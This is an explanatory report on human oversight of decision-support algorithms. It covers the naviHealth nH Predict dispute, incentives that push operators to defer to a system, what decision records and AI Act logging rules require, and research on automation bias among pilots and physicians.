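naviHealth manages nursing-facility care for patients in Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private insurers provide the benefits of the federal health scheme for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with others in a database of six million and estimates how long she will need to stay. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) summarises an investigation by the reporters Casey Ross and Bob Herman. They found that the company told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected,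 and later within 1%. It also told them to time their progress reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected.

According to Ars Technica, the target was 3% in 2022 and 1% in 2023, and staff who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager said naviHealth fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork, so her case does not show whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone.

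For one patient in the investigation, the algorithm projected a stay of 16.6 days, and one per cent of that is about four hours. STAT's *Denied by AI* describes the target as an overall one, so a case manager could presumably have let one patient stay longer and still met it. But she would have had to offset the extra days with shorter stays for other patients, whatever their condition.

The company has consistently replied that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that it does not use the tool to decide coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients and their families, details this position and supports it with sworn declarations. Care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, can approve a longer stay but cannot deny one. If a coordinator can't establish that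 the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators do use nH Predict's estimate to help decide when to review a patient, but they make the final choice of dates.

If this account is accurate, the algorithm denied nobody care by itself, but coordinators still had an incentive to follow its estimate. On the review date, a coordinator can approve more days, which in effect overrides the estimate, or refer the patient to a medical director, who may end the coverage. A coordinator whose job depends on matching the estimate has a reason to refer a borderline patient. Denials could then rise even if every director judged every case independently.

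In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators since November 2017. UnitedHealth had argued that the coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators do not deny coverage, but the judge called documents about the coordinators "directly relevant". She also required the company to disclose how its internal AI review board had overseen nH Predict. The ruling concerns what evidence the plaintiffs may see, and the judge left open whether the tool had determined coverage.

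The evidence about the medical directors conflicts. Ross and Herman describe a naviHealth director who, two days before the payment denial, cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. According to one of the company's own declarations, until May 2023 staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred an admission request to a director. A report in the file shows that the director could have seen the estimate, but not that it changed the decision. The case Ross and Herman describe is harder to reconcile with the company's account of how naviHealth works, although that patient belonged to another insurer's plan.

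Figures on denials don't settle the matter either. The court's order cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company points out that the investigation also covered other automated tools, and UnitedHealth had brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as the algorithm.

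The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal and calls this the algorithm's error rate. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate could be far higher than the share of all denials that were wrong. The complaint also says that roughly 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance. If appeals are anywhere near that rare, a coordinator who helps end a stay too early will seldom hear about it, while the extra days she approves count against her target.

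The lawsuit may never establish whether the individual denials were medically reasonable. In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), dated 1 September, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their expert witnesses, so the main question remains undecided.

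### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

An organisation can discourage overrides without threatening anyone, by making them more work than acceptance. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends the next case or action for an immigration official to consider. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on training manuals for the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but they could accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason. The Home Office described the tool as a rules-based system for organising work and said that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation on its merits.

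The Home Office could have a sensible purpose in asking for these reasons. Written objections show managers where the rules work badly, and having to write them may stop officials from rejecting good recommendations on a whim. A prioritisation tool also does less harm than one that decides who must leave the country, provided officials make a fresh decision on each case.

The extra work of explaining rejections still adds up. Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and each written explanation takes six minutes. If she rejects ten recommendations, she spends an hour on explanations and has to make up that time on other cases. An official who is behind on her work and only mildly doubtful about a recommendation has good reason to accept it.

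Requiring officials to explain only their overrides also produces one-sided evidence. When a case goes wrong after an override, a reviewer can find weaknesses in the official's explanation, but an acceptance leaves no reasoning to examine. An official who disagreed after careful thought therefore gives reviewers more to criticise than one who accepted the recommendation without reading the file.

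The Home Office could ask staff for a short reason whether they follow the system or override it, or ask for reasons in a random sample of each. It could also decide when to require reasons based on what is at stake for the person affected. Arizona's health insurance rule takes that approach by requiring individual review of denials but not of approvals.

### When deference is safer for the operator

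These pressures can lead to **defensive acceptance**, in which an operator follows advice she doubts because following it protects her from blame. A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be.

Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, given what the operator knows. A failed acceptance costs her *A* in blame, and a failed override costs her *B*. Overriding also costs her *E* in extra work, however it turns out. Her expected cost is *pA* if she accepts and (1 − *p*)*B* + *E* if she overrides. Overriding is better for her only when

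*p* > (*B* + *E*) / (*A* + *B*).

If both mistakes do equal harm to the person affected, that person is better off with an override whenever the advice is more likely wrong than right, which means *p* is above 50%. The operator has the same threshold if both mistakes bring her equal blame and overriding takes no extra work. If a failed override brings five times as much blame as following wrong advice, her threshold rises to five in six, or about 83%. Between 50% and 83%, she protects herself by accepting advice that is probably wrong.

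In 100 cases where the advice has a 70% chance of being wrong, accepting it every time would harm about 70 people, and overriding it every time would harm about 30. The operator can expect blame of 70*A* for accepting and 150*A* for overriding. If she minimizes her own blame by always accepting the advice, about 40 more people will be harmed than if she always overrides it.

The extra work of overriding can have the same effect even when the blame is equal. If *A* and *B* are equal and the work is half as bad for her as the blame for one mistake, her threshold is 75%. If the work is as bad for her as the blame for a failed acceptance, she never gains by overriding, even when she is certain that the advice is wrong. This could easily happen where failed acceptances go unnoticed, because *A* is then close to zero.

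Real operators don't make this calculation, and many will accept some personal risk to protect a patient or a claimant. The jury experiments measured how others assign blame, not how doctors respond to it. The naviHealth accounts are closer to evidence of how people respond, but they come from a disputed case and a few former employees.

Following the system can also carry more blame than overriding it. Under the 2019 analysis, a doctor who follows unusual advice takes a greater legal risk than one who rejects it, which encourages doctors to override the system to protect themselves. Accepting the system's output can be risky for operators too, since those in Elish's moral crumple zones took blame for failures that began in the automation.

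Punishing an operator for defensive acceptance would raise *A*, but it would also penalise people who accepted advice for good reasons and were unlucky. The deployer has better options because it controls much of *B* and *E*. It can drop targets for agreement with the system and allow time for overrides in the workload. It can also record the system's error rates, so anyone who later judges a failed override knows how often the rejected warnings were false.

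## What records show what the system recommended and what the operator saw?

An auditor who arrives weeks after a decision depends on what the organisation stored at the time. A **decision record** covers one decision and stores the inputs, the recommendation, what the display showed, the operator's action, the times and the reasons. The table shows a short, invented record for the grid dispatcher who accepted a forecast of 10,000 MW and added a margin.

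| Field | Invented entry | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Case and time** | Evening peak, 14 January; order given at 14:32 | Which decision this was, and what came before it |
| **Input data and their age** | Weather forecast from 06:00; demand readings up to 14:15 | Whether the fault lay in the model or in its data |
| **Model, configuration and prompt version** | Model 4.2, winter weekday settings; no prompt | Which system gave the advice, and whether others received the same fault |
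| **Full output** | Issued 14:20: peak of 10,000 MW, range 9,200 to 11,500 MW | What the system recommended, and how firmly |
| **Display** | Main screen opened 14:24, showing "10,000 MW"; range on a second tab, not opened | What the dispatcher could see when she decided |
| **Action, reason and identity** | Dispatcher 17 committed 10,800 MW; "standard 8% margin" | Who decided, what she did and why |
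| **Other information available** | Warning of an early cold front, received 13:50; shift supervisor opened it at 14:05 | What she knew or should have known |
| **Outcome (added next day)** | Peak of 11,300 MW; emergency purchases and power cuts | Whether the decision turned out well |

The system had produced a range that included the actual peak, but someone had placed it on a second tab. The supervisor had a weather warning, and nothing in the record shows that he passed it on. The auditor therefore has to ask about the display and the supervisor as well as the dispatcher and the 8% margin.

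### What goes into each field

An inaccurate clock can make the record show events in the wrong order. Suppose the forecasting server's clock runs three minutes fast. A revised forecast that arrived at 14:30, two minutes before the dispatcher acted, would be stamped 14:33 and appear to have arrived a minute after the dispatcher acted. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging by AI systems, requires timestamps to be accurate enough for the type of event. It also recommends that log entries follow the order of events where technically feasible.

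Saving a link to the input data may not be enough, because databases change. If a doctor uses a blood result on Monday and the hospital laboratory corrects it on Tuesday, a reviewer who follows the link on Wednesday will find a value the doctor didn't have. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, suggests unique identifiers for training and reference datasets. Such identifiers also work for the data behind a single recommendation, provided the deployer keeps the old version.

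The deployer also has to record settings outside the model, because the model's version number doesn't identify the whole system. Suppose a hospital's tool scores patients from 0 to 1 and gives a warning above a threshold that the hospital sets. A score of 0.65 triggers a warning if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7, even with the same model and data. For a system built on a language model, the deployer also has to save the prompt (the written instructions) and any documents the system looked up. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed design for systems of AI agents, Sharma and Shah (2026) say an operator should be able to establish, among other things, the origin and age of such material.

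In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) classify the ways organisations fall short of the AI Act. They treat logs that don't identify the system's version as a separate failure, because nobody can reproduce the output from them. They tested their classification on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, too few to show how common the failure is.

The output field should include the system's lower-ranked alternatives and the confidence it reported for each option. A diagnostic tool that gives two diagnoses 51% and 49% supports the first much less strongly than one that gives them 90% and 10%. If the deployer stores only the top diagnosis, the two records look identical, and a reviewer may fault a doctor for overriding a diagnosis that the tool rated barely more likely than the alternative.

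Recording only "accepted" or "overridden" loses information about what the operator did. A dispatcher might change a recommended 10,000 MW to 10,100, pass the decision to a supervisor or let the recommendation expire. If the record contains her actual order, the auditor can decide later which of these count as overrides.

The auditor needs the operator's identity to establish what authority she had. A shared login does not reliably show who decided, and a nurse may enter an order that a doctor gave by telephone. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. It asks for the reviewer's name, her authority to decide, what should prompt her to intervene and how she can escalate a problem. Most of this rarely changes, so the deployer can store it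 once and link each decision to the version in force that day.

A deployer cannot store everything an operator might have known, but it can choose in advance which sources matter, such as weather warnings, telephone calls and notes from the previous shift, and preserve them as they stood at the time of each decision. Without these records, a reviewer can judge how the dispatcher used the forecast but not whether other information should have made her doubt it.

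The outcome belongs in a separate part of the record, so that a reviewer can judge whether the decision was reasonable before learning how it turned out. This limits hindsight bias. It also helps limit that bias if the operator writes down her reasons before anyone knows the result, although those reasons can still be inaccurate.

### What was on the screen

A stored output proves what the system produced, but the display software may have rounded it, placed it below other items or failed to load it. The dispatcher's range was in the file but never appeared on her main screen.

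*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, considers a clinician who overrides a high-confidence recommendation. The opening post claims that many organisations could show that the override happened, but far fewer could show six months later what the clinician saw. One reply argues that unless software captures what was on the screen and whether she could still intervene at that moment, later paperwork can't restore those facts. The claim about organisations rests on no survey, and the person who started the discussion later promoted a record-keeping framework there, but the argument about timing holds even if that claim is wrong.

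A deployer can record the display in several ways, each with drawbacks. A screenshot shows if a panel failed to load, but it is hard to search and may include other people's data. Saving the data sent to the screen and the version of the display software lets the deployer rebuild the view later. This takes less space, but the rebuilt view will be wrong if the software malfunctioned at the time. A log of when the operator opened and closed each panel shows whether she could have seen the range before she acted, but not whether she read or understood it. Combining these methods gives a stronger record than using any one alone. The ISO/IEC draft allows for this, since it mentions both screenshots and a "user override event" as examples of what a log can contain.

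### Flight recorders

For decades, airliners have carried one automatic recorder for flight data, such as speed, altitude and control movements, and another for cockpit sounds. The crew doesn't choose what to keep, and manufacturers build the recorders to survive a crash. Searchers recovered both recorders of Air France Flight 447 from the Atlantic seabed almost two years after the accident.

Even these recorders did not fully capture what a pilot saw. The data recorder stored the airspeed shown on the left-hand display but not the one on the right, where the pilot flying the aircraft sat. French investigators could therefore reconstruct the aircraft's movements in much more detail than what his instruments showed him. They recommended recording the flight information shown on both sides and installing cameras that capture the whole instrument panel.

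Recorders can also lose evidence by design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and it recorded over the event because nobody stopped it in time. A deployer that deletes its logs on a schedule runs the same risk unless someone is responsible for stopping deletion after a complaint. The risk is greater for many AI-assisted decisions because mistakes such as a wrongly refused benefit may go unnoticed for years, while an airline knows within minutes that something has gone wrong.

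### Running the model again

An auditor who has no stored output may try to recreate it by giving the system the same case. But the provider may have updated the model since, perhaps without telling the deployer, or withdrawn the old version, and the input data may have changed too. Unless the auditor can restore both the original model and the original data, the new output may differ from what the system recommended at the time.

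Rerunning a language model with the same prompt may not reproduce the recommendation the operator saw, because the model usually picks each piece of text at random according to probabilities it calculates. Suppose a system that advises benefits officials recommends "approve" for a certain claim 70% of the time and "refer for checks" the other 30%. The original run and one rerun would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so a single rerun is weak evidence of what the official saw. Switching off the random choice reduces the variation but may not remove it, because small rounding differences between runs can change which piece of text the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

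Many reruns are more useful than one, if the auditor has the original version and inputs. Suppose an official says the system recommended refusing a claim, but none of 100 reruns does so. If the system gave that advice even 5% of the time, the chance of never seeing it in 100 runs would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Her account then looks doubtful, though the auditor still can't rule out a rare answer or a display fault.

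A conventional forecasting model with no random element should give the same result whenever it is run with the same inputs and settings. The appliedAI Institute recommends giving each run of the process that builds a model a unique identifier, so that engineers can reconstruct the model. If the deployer has also kept the settings and inputs, the auditor can rerun the forecast to check the stored output. A mismatch suggests that the record is incomplete or that someone has altered it.

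### Detecting changes to a record

A deployer facing a lawsuit or an operator expecting criticism has a motive to alter records in their own favor. **Tamper-evident storage** makes changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible.

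The system stores each record together with the code of the one before it. Suppose record 101 has the code 7f3a (real codes are much longer). Record 102 includes 7f3a and has the code c21e, which the system copies into record 103. If someone later rewrites the dispatcher's reason in record 102, its code changes to 9b04. Record 103 still contains c21e, so the codes no longer match and the auditor can see where the chain breaks.

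A person who controls the whole database could alter a record and recalculate every later code to hide the change. The deployer can guard against this by sending the latest code each evening to an outside body, such as a regulator or a timestamping service. If someone later altered an older record, the recalculated chain would not match the code held outside. They could still change that day's records before the deployer sends the code, so sending it more often leaves less time for tampering.

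The method can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. A false reason stays in the log permanently, so even an honest correction has to be a new entry that leaves the original visible. Under the ISO/IEC draft, logging can include checks that log data are accurate, complete and free of tampering.

### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs, and the EU has postponed all three to December 2027 or later. In the European Commission's text, *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, or the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

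The article does not impose a general duty to log the human's response. A provider could reasonably decide that overrides are relevant to monitoring, since a sudden rise in them may be the first sign of a fault, but another could log only inputs, outputs and errors and argue that it had complied. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the system must be able to log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not list whether those people agreed with the match.

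Driouich and colleagues treat the operator's identity as a mandatory log field for high-risk systems in general. Recording it is sensible for an audit, but Article 12 expressly requires it only for remote biometric identification.

*Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep these automatic logs. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Reasons that an operator types into a separate case-management program may fall outside both duties, because the AI system did not generate them. A deployer whose provider hosts the system may control few logs, so it needs a contract that gives it access.

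Many disputes last longer than six months. The grid company could delete the record of 14 January in mid-July, before a customer sued in September. In the naviHealth case, the court's 2026 order covered documents going back to November 2017. A deployer that reviews medical or benefits decisions can argue that its purpose calls for a longer period, but data protection law favors shorter retention. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules, which leaves the deployer to justify anything longer.

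### The US health rule and the logging standards

A US rule, HTI-1, is more specific about the human's response but covers a narrower set of systems. The health department finalised it in December 2023, and it sets conditions for certifying electronic health record software. Certified software must let users give feedback on certain decision support, and must be able to export a record of the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location.

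This requirement covers what the rule calls evidence-based interventions, such as a reminder that follows a clinical guideline, but not predictive tools, which base their recommendations on patterns in training data. So an auditor may find a standard record of how a doctor responded to a simple reminder but none for a machine-learning warning about the same patient. The list also has no field for what the screen showed. In December 2025 the department proposed cutting many of its certification requirements, including those for information about how predictive tools work, so an auditor has to check which version applied on the date of the decision.

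Technical standards could fill some of the gaps in the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on AI logging, had reached the final draft stage. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), the German standards body's project page, lists the international text as a 2026 standard and the European version as a final draft. A companion European standard, *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (BSI, 2026), is less advanced, with a draft dated 28 May. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical detail and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding law.

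Neither standard guarantees auditors the record they need. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, notes that the international draft lists user or operator interventions among the events that trigger logging. The information it lists for the log is mainly error details, with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. It doesn't mention what the display showed or the operator's reasons. The 2025 draft also lets each organisation choose which events to log based on its own risk assessment, so two hospitals could follow the standard and keep quite different records of the same kind of override.

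### The costs of recording

Storage is usually the smallest cost. A deployer that saves a 500-kilobyte screenshot for each of 1,000 decisions a day needs about 180 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap hard drive. But continuous video of six control-room screens, at one gigabyte an hour each, would take about 53,000 gigabytes a year, and someone would have to search it. The ISO/IEC draft also warns that logging adds complexity and can slow the AI system down.

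Privacy is harder to manage. A record detailed enough to reconstruct a medical decision contains the patient's history, and a screenshot may also show the next patient on the list. The deployer can restrict who may open the records and delete what it no longer needs. Deleting an entry would break a tamper-evident chain, but the deployer can keep personal details in a separate file and store only the file's code in the chain. It can then delete the file without breaking the chain, although the code may still count as personal data if someone can link it to the patient.

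Managers can also use these records to monitor staff. The times that help an auditor work out what a caseworker could have read also let a manager rank caseworkers by speed. Former naviHealth employees describe something similar. The company could enforce its targets only by measuring how closely case managers followed the algorithm. Article 26(7), in the European Commission's text, requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but it doesn't limit what a manager may do with the logs.

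Aviation has dealt with this conflict through international rules that limit the release of cockpit voice recordings, so that pilots have less reason to fear them. Pilots' unions have still opposed cameras in the cockpit. A hospital could similarly let its safety team open detailed records but bar managers from using them in routine appraisals. It couldn't promise complete protection, because a court may order disclosure, as the judge did in the naviHealth case.

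Written reasons can be uninformative because people write them to satisfy the form. If a doctor must pick a reason from a menu before closing a program, she may pick the first plausible one when she is busy. An auditor who finds "clinical judgement" beside 150 of 200 overrides learns very little. A contributor to the Futurium discussion makes the same complaint about that phrase and proposes a fuller record of the question the clinician faced, what she was trying to protect, the limits of her authority, and her reasoning, including what remained uncertain.

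Such a record would be better evidence, but writing one takes much longer than picking a reason from a menu. Another contributor suggests that AI tools could capture the context automatically. They could save the screen, the version and the times, but they can't supply reasons that the official never gave.

A deployer such as the Home Office could limit how much operators have to write by asking for full reasons only in high-stakes cases and a random sample of the rest. Software should still store the fields it records automatically for every decision, because an auditor can't know in advance which one someone will challenge. Driouich and colleagues count logging only a sample of decisions as a compliance gap.

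The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. A deployer can test the records early by asking someone who wasn't there to reconstruct a few recent decisions from them. If that person can't tell whether the dispatcher had the range on her screen, the deployer can change the logging before an accident happens.

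## How does automation bias change what operators do?

A decision record can show that the forecast range was on the dispatcher's screen, but not why she ignored it. People who work with a usually reliable system tend to check it less and doubt themselves when they disagree with it, which can lead to automation bias. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and more recently with doctors.

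### Checking, weighing and anchoring

Operators often stop checking a system that has worked well for years, and some of this is sensible. Suppose a dispatcher receives 20 forecasts a day, one in 500 is badly wrong, and a proper check takes six minutes. Checking them all would take two hours a day and catch one bad forecast every 25 days, or one per 50 hours of checking. Few managers would ask for that. The habit becomes a bias if she also skips the check on the rare evening when the forecast is likely to be wrong and an error would be expensive.

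An operator can also look at contrary evidence and give it too little weight. The dispatcher might read the warning of an early cold front but assume that the model has allowed for it, even though the model ran on weather data from six that morning. More checking would not help her, because she has already seen the evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) concludes that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

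**Anchoring** is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. Without the forecast, the dispatcher might look at the weather and last week's demand and estimate 11,000 MW. If she sees the forecast of 10,000 MW first, she may raise it only to 10,300 MW and feel that she has allowed generously for the cold. If she wrote down her own estimate before seeing the forecast, she would notice the 1,000 MW gap.

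All three habits can produce the same record, an accepted forecast, but they need different remedies. Spot checks may restore an operator's attention without reducing anchoring. Having her decide before she sees the advice should reduce anchoring, but it won't help if she then abandons her own answer because she trusts the system more than herself.

### Errors in the cockpit

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an **omission error**, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. In a **commission error**, the operator takes a wrong action because the system recommended it, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it.

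*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the computer. Those who relied on their instruments alone did better overall and had much higher response rates than those who had the computer.

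A NASA report, *Automation*, compared people's performance on the same events with and without a decision aid. It attributes the omission errors to the aid rather than to carelessness during long monitoring tasks, because people who worked without the aid did not show the same pattern. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail.

The value of such an aid therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose people respond correctly to 90% of events without the aid, 93% when it works and 60% when it fails. They gain three percentage points when it works and lose 30 when it fails, so the aid lowers their overall accuracy if it fails on more than one event in eleven.

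Professional pilots are also vulnerable to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of most dials, in scenarios where they could make either kind of error. Holding some pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

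The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. An honest operator may therefore tell a reviewer that a second instrument confirmed the system's advice when it did not. The reviewer can correct her account by checking it against a record of the display, which an interview alone does not provide.

### A diagnostic system that gets worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a system deteriorates during use. They recruited 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy in steps over four blocks of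 ten recordings.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of physicians using it |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90% | 81% |
| **2** | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians without it |
| **3** | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than physicians without it |
| **4** | 0% | 58% |

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers, which show how well physicians did without help, did not become significantly less accurate from block to block, so the decline in the accuracy of final answers came from bad advice rather than harder recordings.

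Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. In the last block, the picture of the heart sound did not match the audio. Anyone who had understood the situation by then could have scored 100% by reversing every recommendation.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice did not protect people, contrary to what Schlicker and colleagues expected. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, while those who saw the advice first were right 65% of the time. Each group had 24 people and individual scores varied widely, so this is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

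The participants who judged first also became less confident in their first answers, though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves rather than the AI, which they knew as a 96% accurate system. These participants had formed an independent view and then gave it up, so if that explanation is right, anchoring wasn't the main problem.

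### Wrong advice from a language model

A chatbot's fluent justification for a wrong diagnosis may make the mistake harder to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. One group had access to the original recommendations, and the other to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

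About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed-advice group's averages include the three cases without planted errors. If reasoning scores in those cases were unaffected, the adjusted drop in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

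The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped the first group rather than how much bad advice harmed the second. A separate experiment with 223 healthcare professionals did have a baseline. In that experiment, correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

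Experience gives operators some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed the suggested grades came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

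### Advice under time pressure

Wrong advice did much less damage in an experiment on emergency care. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The participants had no AI support in some cases, a running summary of the patient's condition in others, and the summary followed by a recommendation in the rest. One in four recommendations was wrong.

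Participants' odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as without AI support. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with a correct recommendation and those with a wrong one, although a comparison of this size could miss a moderate effect.

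The timing probably explains much of this. The recommendation appeared only after the case description ended, and by then most participants had chosen an answer. In about a third of decisions, participants had moved on to the next case and never saw the recommendation. Participants saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions, but they switched to a wrong answer only twice after seeing it. Correct recommendations led them to replace a wrong answer with the right one 15 times.

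These providers had in effect judged first, like half of the participants in the heart-sound study, but they were much harder to mislead. They were judging emergencies they had trained for, with a full account of the patient. The heart-sound participants had only a recording and a few details, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts as middling. Judging first may work only for people who are confident enough in their first judgement to stick to it.

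In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 87 of 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, who handled emergencies in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI system that detected faults early, warned of the consequences and listed the steps to recover. Another group had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. In two simpler emergencies, the AI group reacted faster and restored the tank pressure sooner, but was no less likely to fail outright.

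The third emergency was harder, with a reactor at risk of overheating while alarms flooded the screen. The AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any other measure. The estimated chance of success was 31% with the AI and 36% without it in one statistical model, and 45% and 43% in another. The experiment was not designed to test wrong advice, so it can't measure automation bias. But it gives reviewers a reason not to assume that AI support made an operator's job easier, since the support made the least difference in the emergency where people most needed it.

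### When operators reject good advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, can appear in the same experiment as automation bias. In the first block of heart sounds, the AI was right nine times out of ten, but the physicians using it averaged 81%. They would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. On average, they must have rejected nearly one correct recommendation in ten, and more if they also caught the wrong one.

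Cardiologists did something similar in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, a study of a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Five of them read 200 heart ultrasounds, half from patients with severe stenosis. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI rated severe stenosis as highly probable in every one of those cases, but seeing its ratings reduced the misdiagnosis rate only slightly. Most errors involved patients whose pressure readings looked less severe than their condition, and the cardiologists kept making them even when the AI pointed to the correct diagnosis. They had some reason for caution, because the AI also flagged some moderate cases.

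Disuse is harder to interpret when people choose how to consult the system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had access may have distrusted the model, or they may have asked it poor questions.

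Whether people trust a system too much or too little depends partly on which of its errors they can see. A grid dispatcher learns every evening whether the forecast was right, and after one large error she may distrust a system that is still more accurate than she is. A benefits official may never learn that a recommendation was wrong, so she keeps trusting the system. In the heart-sound experiment, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero, but average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, presumably because so few people noticed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. In hospitals, by contrast, frequent false alarms can lead staff to dismiss true warnings as well.

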